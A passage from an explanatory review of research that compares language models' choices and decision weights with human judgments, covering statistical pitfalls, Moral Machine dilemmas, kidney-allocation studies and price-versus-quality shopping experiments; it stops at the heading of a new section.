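The weights of a model with very little noise are also hard to estimate. In the earlier example, the weight of income was the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27. If a model picks the richer applicant in all one hundred pairs, the odds are 100 to 0, and their logarithm is infinite. Statisticians call this problem *separation*. When some weighted sum of the features predicts every choice, multiplying all its weights by ten improves the fit, so there is no best set of weights. The software stops at some large estimate, which depends more on the software's settings than on the model.

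Even the proportions among the weights may be uncertain. A noiseless decider with weights of 5 and 2.5 makes the same choices between options with two yes-or-no features as one with weights of 5 and 4, because the first feature outweighs the second in both cases. A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite but doesn't add the missing information, and it makes the size of the weights depend partly on the penalty strength the researcher chose.

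A better solution is to use harder cases. Suppose applicant A earns £10,000 more than applicant B. If a model always prefers A when A owes £15,000 more than B, and always prefers B when A owes £25,000 more, then £10,000 of extra income offsets between £15,000 and £25,000 of extra debt in the model's choices. The researcher can narrow this range by testing amounts in between. Where the logits are available, an ordinary linear regression on the difference between them avoids the problem, because the difference shows both which option the model favours and how strongly.

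Nearly constant answers cause a similar difficulty. In one condition, Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it had approved too few applicants, and it then rated 99.5 per cent of applicants a good risk. The regression had almost no variation to explain, and they left the result out of their comparison of weights.

### One model against many people

Many studies compare a single model with the average judgment of all their human participants. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual judgments, so the average is more consistent than the individuals are. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 job candidates. On new cases, a weighted sum of the features correlated with the individual managers' judgments at between 0.45 and 0.70, and with the average of all 16 managers' judgments at 0.74.

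The lens model equation shows how this can make a model look better than it is. If all the managers and a model had exactly the same policy, the model's $R$ were 0.95, and $C$ were zero, the model's judgments would correlate at 0.70 with the managers' average (0.95 × 0.74). Even the two most consistent managers could correlate with each other at no more than 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70). The model would therefore agree more closely with the average than any two managers agree with each other, although they all have the same policy.

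Average weights can also fail to describe anyone in the group. In a group that is half Irenes and half Davids, the pooled weights on income and low debt are about equal. A model that weighs the two equally matches the pooled weights, but its cosine similarity with each lender's weights is only 0.71. If each person has judged enough cases, researchers can avoid this problem by estimating each person's weights separately. With fewer cases, they can use a *hierarchical* regression, which estimates the average weights together with how much they vary from person to person.

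A comparison also needs a human-to-human baseline, because a similarity of 0.7 between a model and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people are. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites studies in which experts' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and at 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. A model that correlated with the experts at 0.77 would agree with them about as much as they agree with each other in medicine, but less than they do in sports forecasting.

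He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, built such a baseline for labels that several people had given to the same items. They first measured agreement among the people with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Then they replaced each person in turn with a language model and measured agreement again each time. They also redrew the items at random many times to see how much the results varied. Finally, they applied an *equivalence test*, which tests whether the real difference is smaller than a threshold the researcher sets for differences too small to matter.

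The model passed as a member of the group on film ratings from the MovieLens collection (p = 0.004) but not on items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data could not establish that the model was equivalent to people, but they don't show that it differed from them either. Conversely, if an ordinary significance test finds no difference between people and a model, the sample may have been too small to detect one.

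The test by He and colleagues concerns choices, but the same idea applies to weights. A researcher can calculate the cosine similarity between every two people's weights and see whether the model's similarity to people falls within that range. Estimation error lowers these similarities, since two imprecise estimates of the same weights rarely have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The human baseline should therefore use the same number of cases per decider as the comparison with the model.

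People should also judge some cases twice, so that researchers can measure how consistent each person is. In a 1978 study of university salaries described by Doherty and colleagues, 42 staff members assigned salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of which were repeats for this purpose.

### Features that go together and features left out

When two features are correlated, a regression may credit the wrong one. Researchers can check for this with *minimal pairs*, which are options that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two numbers, baby names or invented cities they preferred. Many of the options' features were correlated. For example, larger numbers often have larger digit sums.

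Blumer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to choices between randomly paired options, then used it to predict the choices in new minimal pairs. The predicted and actual win rates correlated at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points. In this case, at least, the regression predicted choices well despite the correlated features.

Counting wins in the random pairs would have been misleading. In those pairs, multiples of ten won between 37 and 52 per cent of their comparisons with other numbers, depending on the model. But in the minimal pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points above an even chance. The results may differ partly because numbers ending in zero tend to have lower digit sums, and the models preferred higher sums. Chance may also have contributed, since only about 44 of the 200 random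 pairs included exactly one multiple of ten.

Minimal pairs cannot reveal a feature that nobody has thought of. If a study of lenders records education but omits income, which is correlated with it, the weight on education absorbs part of income's effect. People and a model could then appear to weigh education equally when one of them uses only income. Even omitting a feature that is independent of the rest shrinks all the other logistic weights, because the regression counts its influence as noise.

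To look for hidden causes, Blumer and colleagues generated 25,000 random rankings of the options and used each one to decide every comparison. This showed how often a feature would seem to matter if the model's real preference had nothing to do with it. The test guards against coincidences, but it cannot rule out a hidden feature that is correlated with a listed one, because shuffling the options removes that correlation. When two deciders are compared, a positive $C$ is a sign that both may be responding to a feature that isn't on the list.

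### Order and wording

Blumer and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and asked about it in 50 wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name it saw first 82 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 51 per cent of the time. Even when every pair appears in both orders, the regression needs the constant $b_0$. Leaving it out turns a preference for the first name into noise and makes the weights too small.

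Wording accounted for about 1 to 20 per cent of the variation in win rates, depending on the model and the kind of option. Some of its effects had no obvious cause, but others were easy to understand. For example, when asked which name it "would put first", a model nearly always chose the one that came first in the alphabet.

Wording affected noise too. Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers so that as few choices as possible contradicted the ranking. Only 0.2 per cent of choices contradicted it when they asked the model which number it would put first, but a third did when they asked which it "personally" preferred. If people answer one wording and a model answers another, the difference in wording could therefore make their weights differ in size, in proportions, or in both. The remedy is to give both the same set of wordings and report how much the weights vary across them.

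*JudgeProfile* (2026) applies a strict version of this check to language models that judge pairs of responses. For each of 87 attributes, it records which response the attribute pointed to in each order of presentation. Only 27 to 64 per cent of these readings were stable across orders for the 19 models in the main analysis. It also calculates agreement on attributes separately for judges that chose the same winner and judges that chose opposite winners, so that agreement on attributes is not confused with agreement on choices.

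### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

Good data can still leave the weights uncertain, because many different sets of weights give almost the same predictions. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed this in 1974 with problems such as predicting students' grades. Weighted sums with random weights of the right sign predicted the outcomes about as well as equations fitted to experts' judgments, and equal weights did better still. Dawes developed the point in a 1979 defence of what he called improper linear models.

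Sheppard's formula shows how little a difference in weights can change choices. Suppose one decider weighs two features equally and another gives the first feature three times the weight of the second. If the features are independent and equally spread out, the two deciders' scores correlate at 0.89, and without noise they agree on 85 per cent of cases. If the features correlate at 0.5, the deciders agree on 91 per cent. With a few dozen noisy choices from each decider, a researcher could easily miss the difference in weights, or find one that disappears in the next sample.

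A model's weights may therefore predict people's choices almost as well as people's own weights do, even when the two sets look different. That may be good enough for someone who only needs forecasts for similar cases, but it would not be for the bank, whose next applicants may combine income and debt in new ways.

A researcher can check how precisely the data determine the weights by resampling the cases at random and re-estimating the weights many times. If the cosine similarity between people's weights and the model's ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across these samples, a reported similarity of 0.6 is too uncertain to mean much. More cases make the estimate more precise, especially cases where competing sets of weights predict different choices.

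Estimated weights can still capture something particular to a person. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 40 accounting students each rated 160 job offers with 19 attributes. Eleven of them later tried to pick out their own weights from a table of all 40 sets. Seven succeeded, though each had only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing correctly.

### A checklist for reading a study

- Did people and the model judge the same cases, with the same wordings and in both orders?
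- Did the features vary independently? If not, did the researchers check the weights with minimal pairs?
- How often did each decider say yes, and how well do the weights predict each decider's choices in new cases?
- Would the similarity measure change if one decider were merely noisier, or if a feature had different units?
- Did the researchers compare the model with individual people, and how similar are two people by the same measure?
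- How much do the weights, and the similarity between them, change from one sample of cases to another?

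## Do models weigh moral considerations as people do?

Researchers have given dozens of language models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. In every dilemma, a car's brakes fail and somebody will die whatever the car does. In an example from Takemoto, the car can either drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

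Nine factors vary between dilemmas. Six describe those at risk: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, physical fitness and social status (high for an executive, for example, and low for a criminal). The other three concern the situation: whether those at risk are pedestrians or passengers, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

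According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the original survey collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people in 233 countries. Its results are average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and the AMCE for age is 49 percentage points in favour of the young.

### The same direction, but not the same strength

In 2023, Takemoto generated up to 50,000 new dilemmas of this kind and computed the AMCEs of four models. Those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people's, and those of Google's PaLM 2 were furthest away. Where models favored the same choices as people, they often did so more strongly, and Takemoto suggested that models may make "more uncompromising decisions".

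PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often replied, falsely, that fewer people would die. The model had probably misread the dilemmas, so this AMCE is poor evidence that it placed a negative value on saving more lives.

A year later, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models. The table gives rounded AMCEs in percentage points for people and two OpenAI models. A positive number means the decider favours the group named first.

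| Factor | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | over 90 | 90 |
| Larger group over smaller | 60 to 70 | over 90 | 70 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 30 to 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Women over men | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 50 | over 50 |
| Physically fit over unfit | 20 | −10 | −10 |

Both models lean the same way as people on every factor in the table except fitness, usually by a larger margin. On age, however, GPT-4o showed a weaker preference than people did, favouring the young by 20 points compared with about 50 for people.

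Other models reversed more of the human preferences. Claude 3 Opus and two related Anthropic models favoured passengers over pedestrians by 40 points, people of low status over those of high status by 30, and less fit people over fitter people by about 50. A result for one version of a model may also not hold for the next. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 70 points, but a later version favoured pedestrians by 70.

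To summarize such differences, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and those of people, counting 100 points as 1. The distance was between 0.6 and 0.8 for GPT-4, between 0.9 and 1.0 for GPT-4o, 1.2 for Claude 3 Opus, and about 2.0 for two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. A model that chose at random in every dilemma would have AMCEs of zero, at a distance of about 1.1 from the rounded human values. By this measure, Claude 3 Opus was no closer to people than a random chooser would be, even though it strongly preferred humans to pets, as people do.

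All these studies compare AMCEs, not logistic weights. None of them measures choice agreement, meaning whether a model and a person made the same choice in the same dilemma.

### What model size and thinking mode change

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models, mostly on 10,000 dilemmas each. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. (For commercial models, these sizes are estimates.) The distance $D$ from people fell as the size $S$ grew, roughly according to

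$D \propto S^{-0.10}$

The distance falls by about 21 per cent when a model is ten times larger, and by half when it is a thousand times larger. The simplest fitted equation predicts a distance of about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters, 1.1 for one with ten billion and 0.7 for one with one trillion. A typical model therefore needs around ten billion parameters to do as well as the coin. Individual models, especially small ones, deviate a lot from this trend, and size accounts for only half of the variation in distance.

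Thinking mode reduced the distance between models and people most when the models were small. Takemoto's coefficients imply a reduction of about 30 per cent at one billion parameters, 20 per cent at ten billion, 9 per cent at a hundred billion and none at a trillion. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a slow improvement would have been hard to detect.

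Size itself may not be the cause, because larger models also tend to be trained with more computation and better methods, and Takemoto could only partly separate these influences. The human AMCEs also come mostly from people in Western countries, so a model that matches them more closely may match people elsewhere less well.

### How much of the distance could be noise?

Less noise makes AMCEs larger, and the table allows a rough check of how much of the difference between GPT-4 and people this explains. When two groups differ only in that one is human and the other is pets, an AMCE of 60 points means that people save the humans 80 per cent of the time, and an AMCE of 90 means that GPT-4 does so 95 per cent of the time. The corresponding logistic weights are ln(80/20), or 1.39, for people and ln(95/5), or 2.94, for GPT-4, which is about 2.1 times as large.

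If GPT-4 differed from people only in having less noise, all its weights would be 2.1 times the human ones. Given the human AMCE of 30 points for obeying the law, GPT-4's would then be 58, and it is actually 60. But the same calculation predicts 21 points for women over men, where GPT-4 has 40, and 21 for pedestrians over passengers, where GPT-4 has 50. For fitness it predicts 41 points, but GPT-4 leans slightly the other way. Lower noise could therefore explain why GPT-4 favours humans, larger groups and the law-abiding so strongly, but not its other differences from people.

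If GPT-4's choices were noisy enough to match people's on humans versus pets, its distance from people on these six factors would fall from about 0.8 to 0.3, so noise could account for more than half of the distance. This is only an illustration, because the AMCEs are rounded and the groups in a real dilemma often differ in several ways at once. A proper test would fit a shared regression to both sets of choices.

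Noise may also affect the trend with size. A very noisy model has AMCEs near zero, which puts it at a distance of about 1.1 from people. As a model with roughly human priorities becomes more consistent, its AMCEs grow toward the human values and then past them. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from greater consistency. Takemoto ran every model at its default settings, so differences in temperature may matter as well.

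The human AMCEs may also be mild because people disagree with one another, even if each person is consistent. If three-quarters of people always spared the child and a quarter never did, the AMCE for age would be 50 points, almost exactly the figure in the survey. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found signs of such disagreement. They took 50 characters from the Moral Machine and had language models decide whom to sacrifice in every pair. They then fitted a statistical model in which each choice follows one of several rankings of the characters.

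Human choices followed three different rankings of whom to save. The most common, behind 59 per cent of the choices, puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another 26 per cent follow a nearly opposite ranking, which puts doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 per cent follow a ranking that is largely unrelated to the other two. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which correlated at 0.68 with the most common human one. The model would look more extreme than people if it were compared with the average of all human choices, but this may only be because people's opposing preferences partly cancel out in the average.

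Other models had several rankings themselves. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. No single ranking can produce this pattern, however noisy the choices are. Chawla and colleagues note that they have not confirmed the rankings by other means, and that errors correlated across comparisons could produce much the same pattern. Their study infers rankings of characters from choices and doesn't estimate weights for separate factors such as age and status.

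### Factors from the psychology of moral judgment

The factors in the Moral Machine mostly concern who dies. Psychologists have also studied how the harm comes about, and *MoCa* was an early test of whether models respond to this as people do. Nie and colleagues took 62 moral stories from four earlier papers. In one, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and others in the building, and someone can save the others by killing him first. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no to whether the action was morally permissible.

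Two experts marked which factors were present in each story. They noted whether the harm was a means to the good outcome or only a side effect of the action, and whether the action involved *personal force*, which means harming someone directly, for example by pushing them, rather than through a device. They also noted whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the person acting benefited, and whether the action targeted the source of the danger, such as a hijacked plane, or its potential victims.

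Before comparing factors, Nie and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's. They classed a story as "ambiguous" if between 40 and 60 per cent of people had said yes, and otherwise as "yes" or "no". GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9 per cent of the stories, the best result of any model, and GPT-3.5-davinci-v3, an older OpenAI model, on 20.2 per cent. But 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47 per cent, and a model that always gave a definite answer could have scored at most 53 per cent. When the researchers asked chat models about a few stories ten times each, they got the same answer every time. Low agreement therefore reflects the models' tendency to give definite answers as well as their moral priorities.

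The AMCEs show that people were less willing to permit harm that involved personal force. Among the models, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency. People tend to find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference for either. People were also more permissive when the person acting would save their own life along with others. Anthropic's first Claude model leaned the same way, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT leaned the opposite way. Several of these estimates are imprecise because the study had few stories.

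Nie and colleagues also checked whether the models had misunderstood the stories, as PaLM 2 seems to have done with its dilemmas. They asked each of four models to explain ten of its moral answers that differed from people's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo each got the facts right in all ten explanations, while a much weaker model got them wrong in three. So at least in the stronger models, the differences came from how they judged the facts. The prompt also mattered, since adding "James is a consequentialist" raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement with people by 8 percentage points.

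### Who gets the kidney?

Trade-offs between considerations are easier to see in a choice between two patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Earlier researchers had asked people about the same pairs. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. In nine pairs they differed in only one feature, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. Each model went through the series 60 times, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation, as a human participant would remember them.

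Like most people, the models mostly gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. People also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people when the patients differed only in dependents, but not when they also differed in age or drinking.

Across all 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of this gap arises because the human answers came from many people, while each set of model answers came from one model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. A hospital that consulted one model repeatedly would hardly ever learn from its answers that reasonable people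 disagree.

A second experiment tested trade-offs more systematically, using eight patient profiles that combined two ages (30 or 70), light or heavy drinking, and good health or skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared the models with 289 people on all 28 pairs of profiles. Every model agreed with people on which two profiles should rank highest and which two lowest. For the four profiles in between, people put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other features, but people sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

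Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the most important feature decides and the others only break ties. Their data cannot confirm it, because the patients were always either the same age or 40 years apart. A model that adds up weighted features would make the same choices if a 40-year age gap outweighed heavy drinking and cancer together. Pairs with an age gap of five or ten years would show whether the DeepSeek models trade age off against other features.

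A third set of pairs included some that had divided people in earlier research. Where one patient was better on every feature, over 90 per cent of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list. People were also willing to count a patient's children as making up for a record of serious crimes, but models often didn't. Lower noise can't explain this result, since less noisy choices based on the majority's priorities would match the majority more often.

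The study compares choices and the order of priority they imply, but it doesn't fit weights. It does show that training can change the models' choices. The researchers *fine-tuned* four open models, or trained them further on a small set of examples, using choices from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The models learned from each person's first 30 choices, and the researchers tested them on the last ten.

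The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58 per cent of the test choices before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 per cent when trained on the same examples. The fine-tuned models gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, and to the patient with more dependents, about as often as people did.

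It was harder to train models to hesitate as people do. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it fairly often. The original models rarely did, and changing the wording of the option made little difference. After fine-tuning, models chose the coin much more often, at roughly the same rate as people, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60 per cent of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

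### Responsible, but still in the draw

Yet in another kidney study, most models left the choice to chance nearly every time. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients, A and B, who needed the same transplant. Only B had damaged their own health, for instance by drinking heavily or smoking. The researchers told each of 12 models to answer as a participant in a study. They ran seven models both with and without thinking mode, and compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

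On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models without thinking mode rated B somewhat less responsible than people did for the disease and for missing out on the kidney, while models with thinking mode gave ratings close to people's.

People and models made very different decisions. When asked whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of them at random, 67.6 per cent of people chose A and 3.2 per cent chose B. Models chose A in 9.4 per cent of cases with thinking mode and 24.7 per cent without it, and nearly all of them usually left the decision to chance. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time. Models also rated deciding by B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a scale from 1 to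 7).

Hosseini and colleagues compare ratings with choices rather than estimating weights by regression. But the patients differ in only one respect, so the choices directly show how much that difference counts. B's behaviour affects both how much blame people assign and who they choose to receive the kidney. It also affects how much blame most of the models assign, but has little effect on who they choose.

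What patient B had known also mattered more to models than to people. The researchers varied whether B knew the risk, could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. People's ratings hardly changed. Models blamed B much less when B had no easy way of knowing, and models without thinking mode then chose A 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.4 per cent when B had known the risk. If another person or an AI system had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe, the models treated B much like someone who could not have known.

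Turning on thinking mode raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models, but it did not make them more likely to give A the kidney. In most of the reasoning traces where a model rated B highly responsible but still left the decision to chance, it first acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, in which models readily gave the kidney to the lighter drinker and rarely tossed a coin. The wording of the third option doesn't explain the difference, because Hosseini and colleagues got much the same result when they tried "flip a coin". The two studies used different generations of models, which may account for some of the contrast. Hosseini and colleagues point instead to the scenarios. They told the models that B's behaviour made no medical difference to the transplant, so it could bear only on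 who deserved the kidney. In the earlier pairs, a model could have taken heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant was less likely to succeed.

A further experiment gives this explanation some support. Models gave priority to the non-smoker in 23 per cent of cases when the treatment was a hip replacement and they were told that smoking complicates recovery, compared with 16 per cent for kidneys and 12 per cent for lung cancer treatment. The increase came from a few models and was not statistically significant across the models as a whole. One of those few, Claude Haiku without thinking mode, always left the kidney and the lung cancer treatment to chance but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time.

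## Do models trade off price, quality and time as people do?

Prices and waiting times can vary in much smaller steps than the 40-year age gap in the kidney experiments. Researchers can therefore use them to estimate trade-off ratios and test whether those ratios change with the occasion, as some economists believe they do for people.

### Jam as a staple and jam as a treat

A shopper may pass over a jar of jam in a supermarket aisle and later buy the same jam, at the same price, from a tasting board. *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shopper categorizes each choice by comparing it with past ones, and the category determines how much attention price and quality get. The aisle resembles earlier occasions of buying staples, so the shopper treats the choice as "buying" and attends mostly to price. Because the tasting board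 resembles eating jam at home, the choice there falls under "consuming", where quality gets the most attention.

The first step is partly random. The probability that the shopper uses category $c$ is

$P(c) = \dfrac{e^{\lambda F_c (1 - d_c)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda F_k (1 - d_k)}}$

where $F_c$ reflects how often and how recently the shopper has used the category, $d_c$ is the distance between the present situation and a typical one in that category, and $\lambda$ governs how consistently the best match wins. This is the logistic choice formula again, extended to any number of options. Because past use counts, someone who was once poor may go on treating most purchases as "buying" after they can afford not to.

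In the simplest version of the theory, a jam of quality $q$ and price $p$ is worth $\alpha q - \eta p$ to a shopper who is buying and $q - \alpha\eta p$ to one who is consuming. $\eta$ is the value of money, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, is the reduced attention to the neglected feature. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 1, and a fancy jam is 5 points better than a standard one and costs $4 more. The fancy jam is then 1.5 points behind in the buying category (0.5 × 5 − 4) and 3 points ahead in the consuming category (5 − 0.5 × 4). The trade-off ratio of quality to price rises from 0.5 when buying to 2 when consuming, although the shopper's tastes are the same.

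Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Wakefield and Inman, which found that people were less sensitive to price when they saw a product as a pleasure than when they saw it as practical.

### A hundred products and five pairs of cues

Sun and colleagues tested whether language models behave as this theory says people do. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent 100 products, such as a chef's knife and an electric toothbrush, each in five versions from budget to luxury. GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each description from 0 to 100 without seeing the price. Each question offered two neighbouring versions of the same product, for example a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminium one at $69.99.

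A sentence or two about the occasion came before the question. Sun and colleagues call these sentences cues, but they describe the shopper's situation rather than features of the products. The cues came in five pairs, with one version in each suggesting pleasure and the other a practical purchase.

| Subject of the cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious, considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
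| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Way of thinking | How the product would improve the experience of using it | How to complete the purchase, and the concrete trade-offs |

A neutral version said only that the shopper needed the product. Presenting the options in both orders brought the total to 8,800 questions. To estimate weights, Sun and colleagues added 88,000 questions in which the price of the better option rose in ten steps to double the original, and 44,000 in which its description varied over five levels of quality. At the lowest quality level, the more expensive option usually scored slightly below the cheaper one.

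They then fitted one regression to the price questions and another to the quality questions:

$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \log r + \beta_{HR}\, H \log r + \text{controls}$

The outcome $\ell$ is the gap between the model's logits for the better and the cheaper option. $H$ is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one. In the price regression, $r$ is the factor that multiplies the better option's price, and in the quality regression, it is the ratio of the two quality scores. The controls account for differences between product pairs, between cue types and between the two orders.

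The test depends on the interaction term $\beta_{HR}$, which is the feature's weight after a pleasure cue minus its weight after a practical one. Sun and colleagues predicted it would be positive in both regressions. The price weight is negative, so a positive interaction brings that weight closer to zero and makes price matter less. The quality weight is positive, so a positive interaction makes quality matter more.

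### The choices shifted, but the weights did not follow the theory

All 12 models chose the better, more expensive option more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The cue about a treat had the largest effect, multiplying the rate by about three and a half, and the cue about a gift card had the smallest, raising it by 36 per cent. After a neutral sentence the models chose much as they did after a pleasure cue, so most of the difference came from the practical cues lowering the rate.

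The results for the weights were different. Sun and colleagues could estimate them for ten models, which with five pairs of cues gives 50 combinations. In 13 of these (26 per cent), price mattered less and quality mattered more after the pleasure cue, as predicted. In 12 per cent both weights moved the opposite way, and in 62 per cent only one moved as predicted. The two versions of the shop cue worked best, producing both predicted shifts in six of the ten models. The cues about the reason for shopping never produced both. No model showed both shifts for all five pairs of cues.

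Every model's choices favored lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. Doubling the price ratio lowered the share of choices going to the more expensive option by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44.

If the direction of each shift were random, both shifts would have gone as predicted in 25 per cent of the combinations. They did so in 26 per cent, so the theory did about as well as chance. It did slightly better on single shifts, 57 of 100 of which went the predicted way. Imprecise estimates probably don't explain this weak result, because Sun and colleagues report that they measured the weights precisely. The cues did change the weights, but mostly in directions that the theory doesn't explain.

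### What a mixed result could hide

However, Sun and colleagues required each weight to move in its own predicted direction, which is stricter than the theory needs. The theory mainly predicts that the trade-off ratio of quality to price rises. In the jam example, both weights do move as predicted, but only if the shopper is equally consistent on both occasions. A cue that makes a model more or less decisive multiplies both weights by the same number, which doesn't change their ratio.

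The invented weights below show how this can affect the result.

| Occasion | Price weight | Quality weight | Trade-off ratio | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a practical cue | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | |
| After a pleasure cue, model equally decisive | −0.8 | 2.4 | 3 | Both shifts as predicted |
| After a pleasure cue, model more decisive | −1.2 | 3.6 | 3 | Mixed |

The last two rows describe the same priorities, since the second set of weights is 1.5 times the first, yet only one counts as human-like.

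A mixed result always means that both weights grew in size or both shrank, which a change in noise alone would also produce. Google's Gemma 27B became less sensitive to both price and quality after the pleasure cue about ways of thinking, while Alibaba's Qwen 8B became more sensitive to both. Sun and colleagues divided each model's logits by their spread on neutral questions, which makes models comparable but does not change the differences between cues within a model.

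The trade-off ratio must have risen in the 13 combinations where both weights moved as predicted, and fallen in the six where both moved the opposite way. In the other 31, it could have risen or fallen. So anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent of the combinations could fit the theory's central prediction. Sun and colleagues don't report the ratios, but they have released the models' responses, so anyone could calculate them.

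The comparison with people is also indirect, because no human participants answered these questions. The predictions come from the theory and from earlier studies that used other materials. A gift card might fail to shift both weights in many people too. Asking a few hundred people the same questions would show what share of them meet the standard that the models failed.

The prompt also matters because its question, "Which option should I choose?", makes the model an adviser rather than a buyer. A human shop assistant would also recommend a cheaper knife to a customer who said they did not want to overpay, whatever the assistant thought of the knives. Sun and colleagues say their cues never mention price or quality, but one practical cue for the chef's knife mentions a page "sorted by price", and its counterpart mentions "quality notes". Cues like these partly indicate what the customer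 cares about. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that models may infer a user's preferences from the context, and that this could explain why GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the most sensitive to it.

### Categories, size and thinking mode

The theory's first step, choosing a category, fits the models better than its second. Sun and colleagues placed eight other shopping problems, for different products and without answers, before a neutral question. Seven open models chose the more expensive option 49 per cent of the time when all eight problems had practical cues, and 74 per cent of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. This resembles the effect of past experience in the theory, where $F_c$ makes a familiar category more likely. It could also mean that the models answered as if all nine problems came from one customer who likes treats.

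Cues had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly pleasurable, like watercolour paints. This alone proves little, because a push of the same size towards the more expensive option always changes the choice rate most when the decision is close. But cues also moved the logits more when the choice had been close after a neutral sentence, and logits, unlike choice rates, have no upper or lower limit.

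Bordalo and colleagues attribute people's sensitivity to context partly to limited attention. If models had a similar limit, larger ones might be less sensitive. The two largest Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive as the smaller Gemma 4B.

Sun and colleagues also ran the four Qwen models in thinking mode. The cues influenced the models' choices at least as much as they had without it, and significantly more in two of the models. For the pair of cues about ways of thinking, all four models now showed both of the shifts in weights that the theory predicts, which not all of them had done without thinking mode. These cues come close to an instruction to focus on enjoyment or on practicalities, so the models may have just followed the instruction more thoroughly. For the other four pairs, thinking mode had no consistent effect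 on the weights.

### A smaller reward sooner or a larger one later

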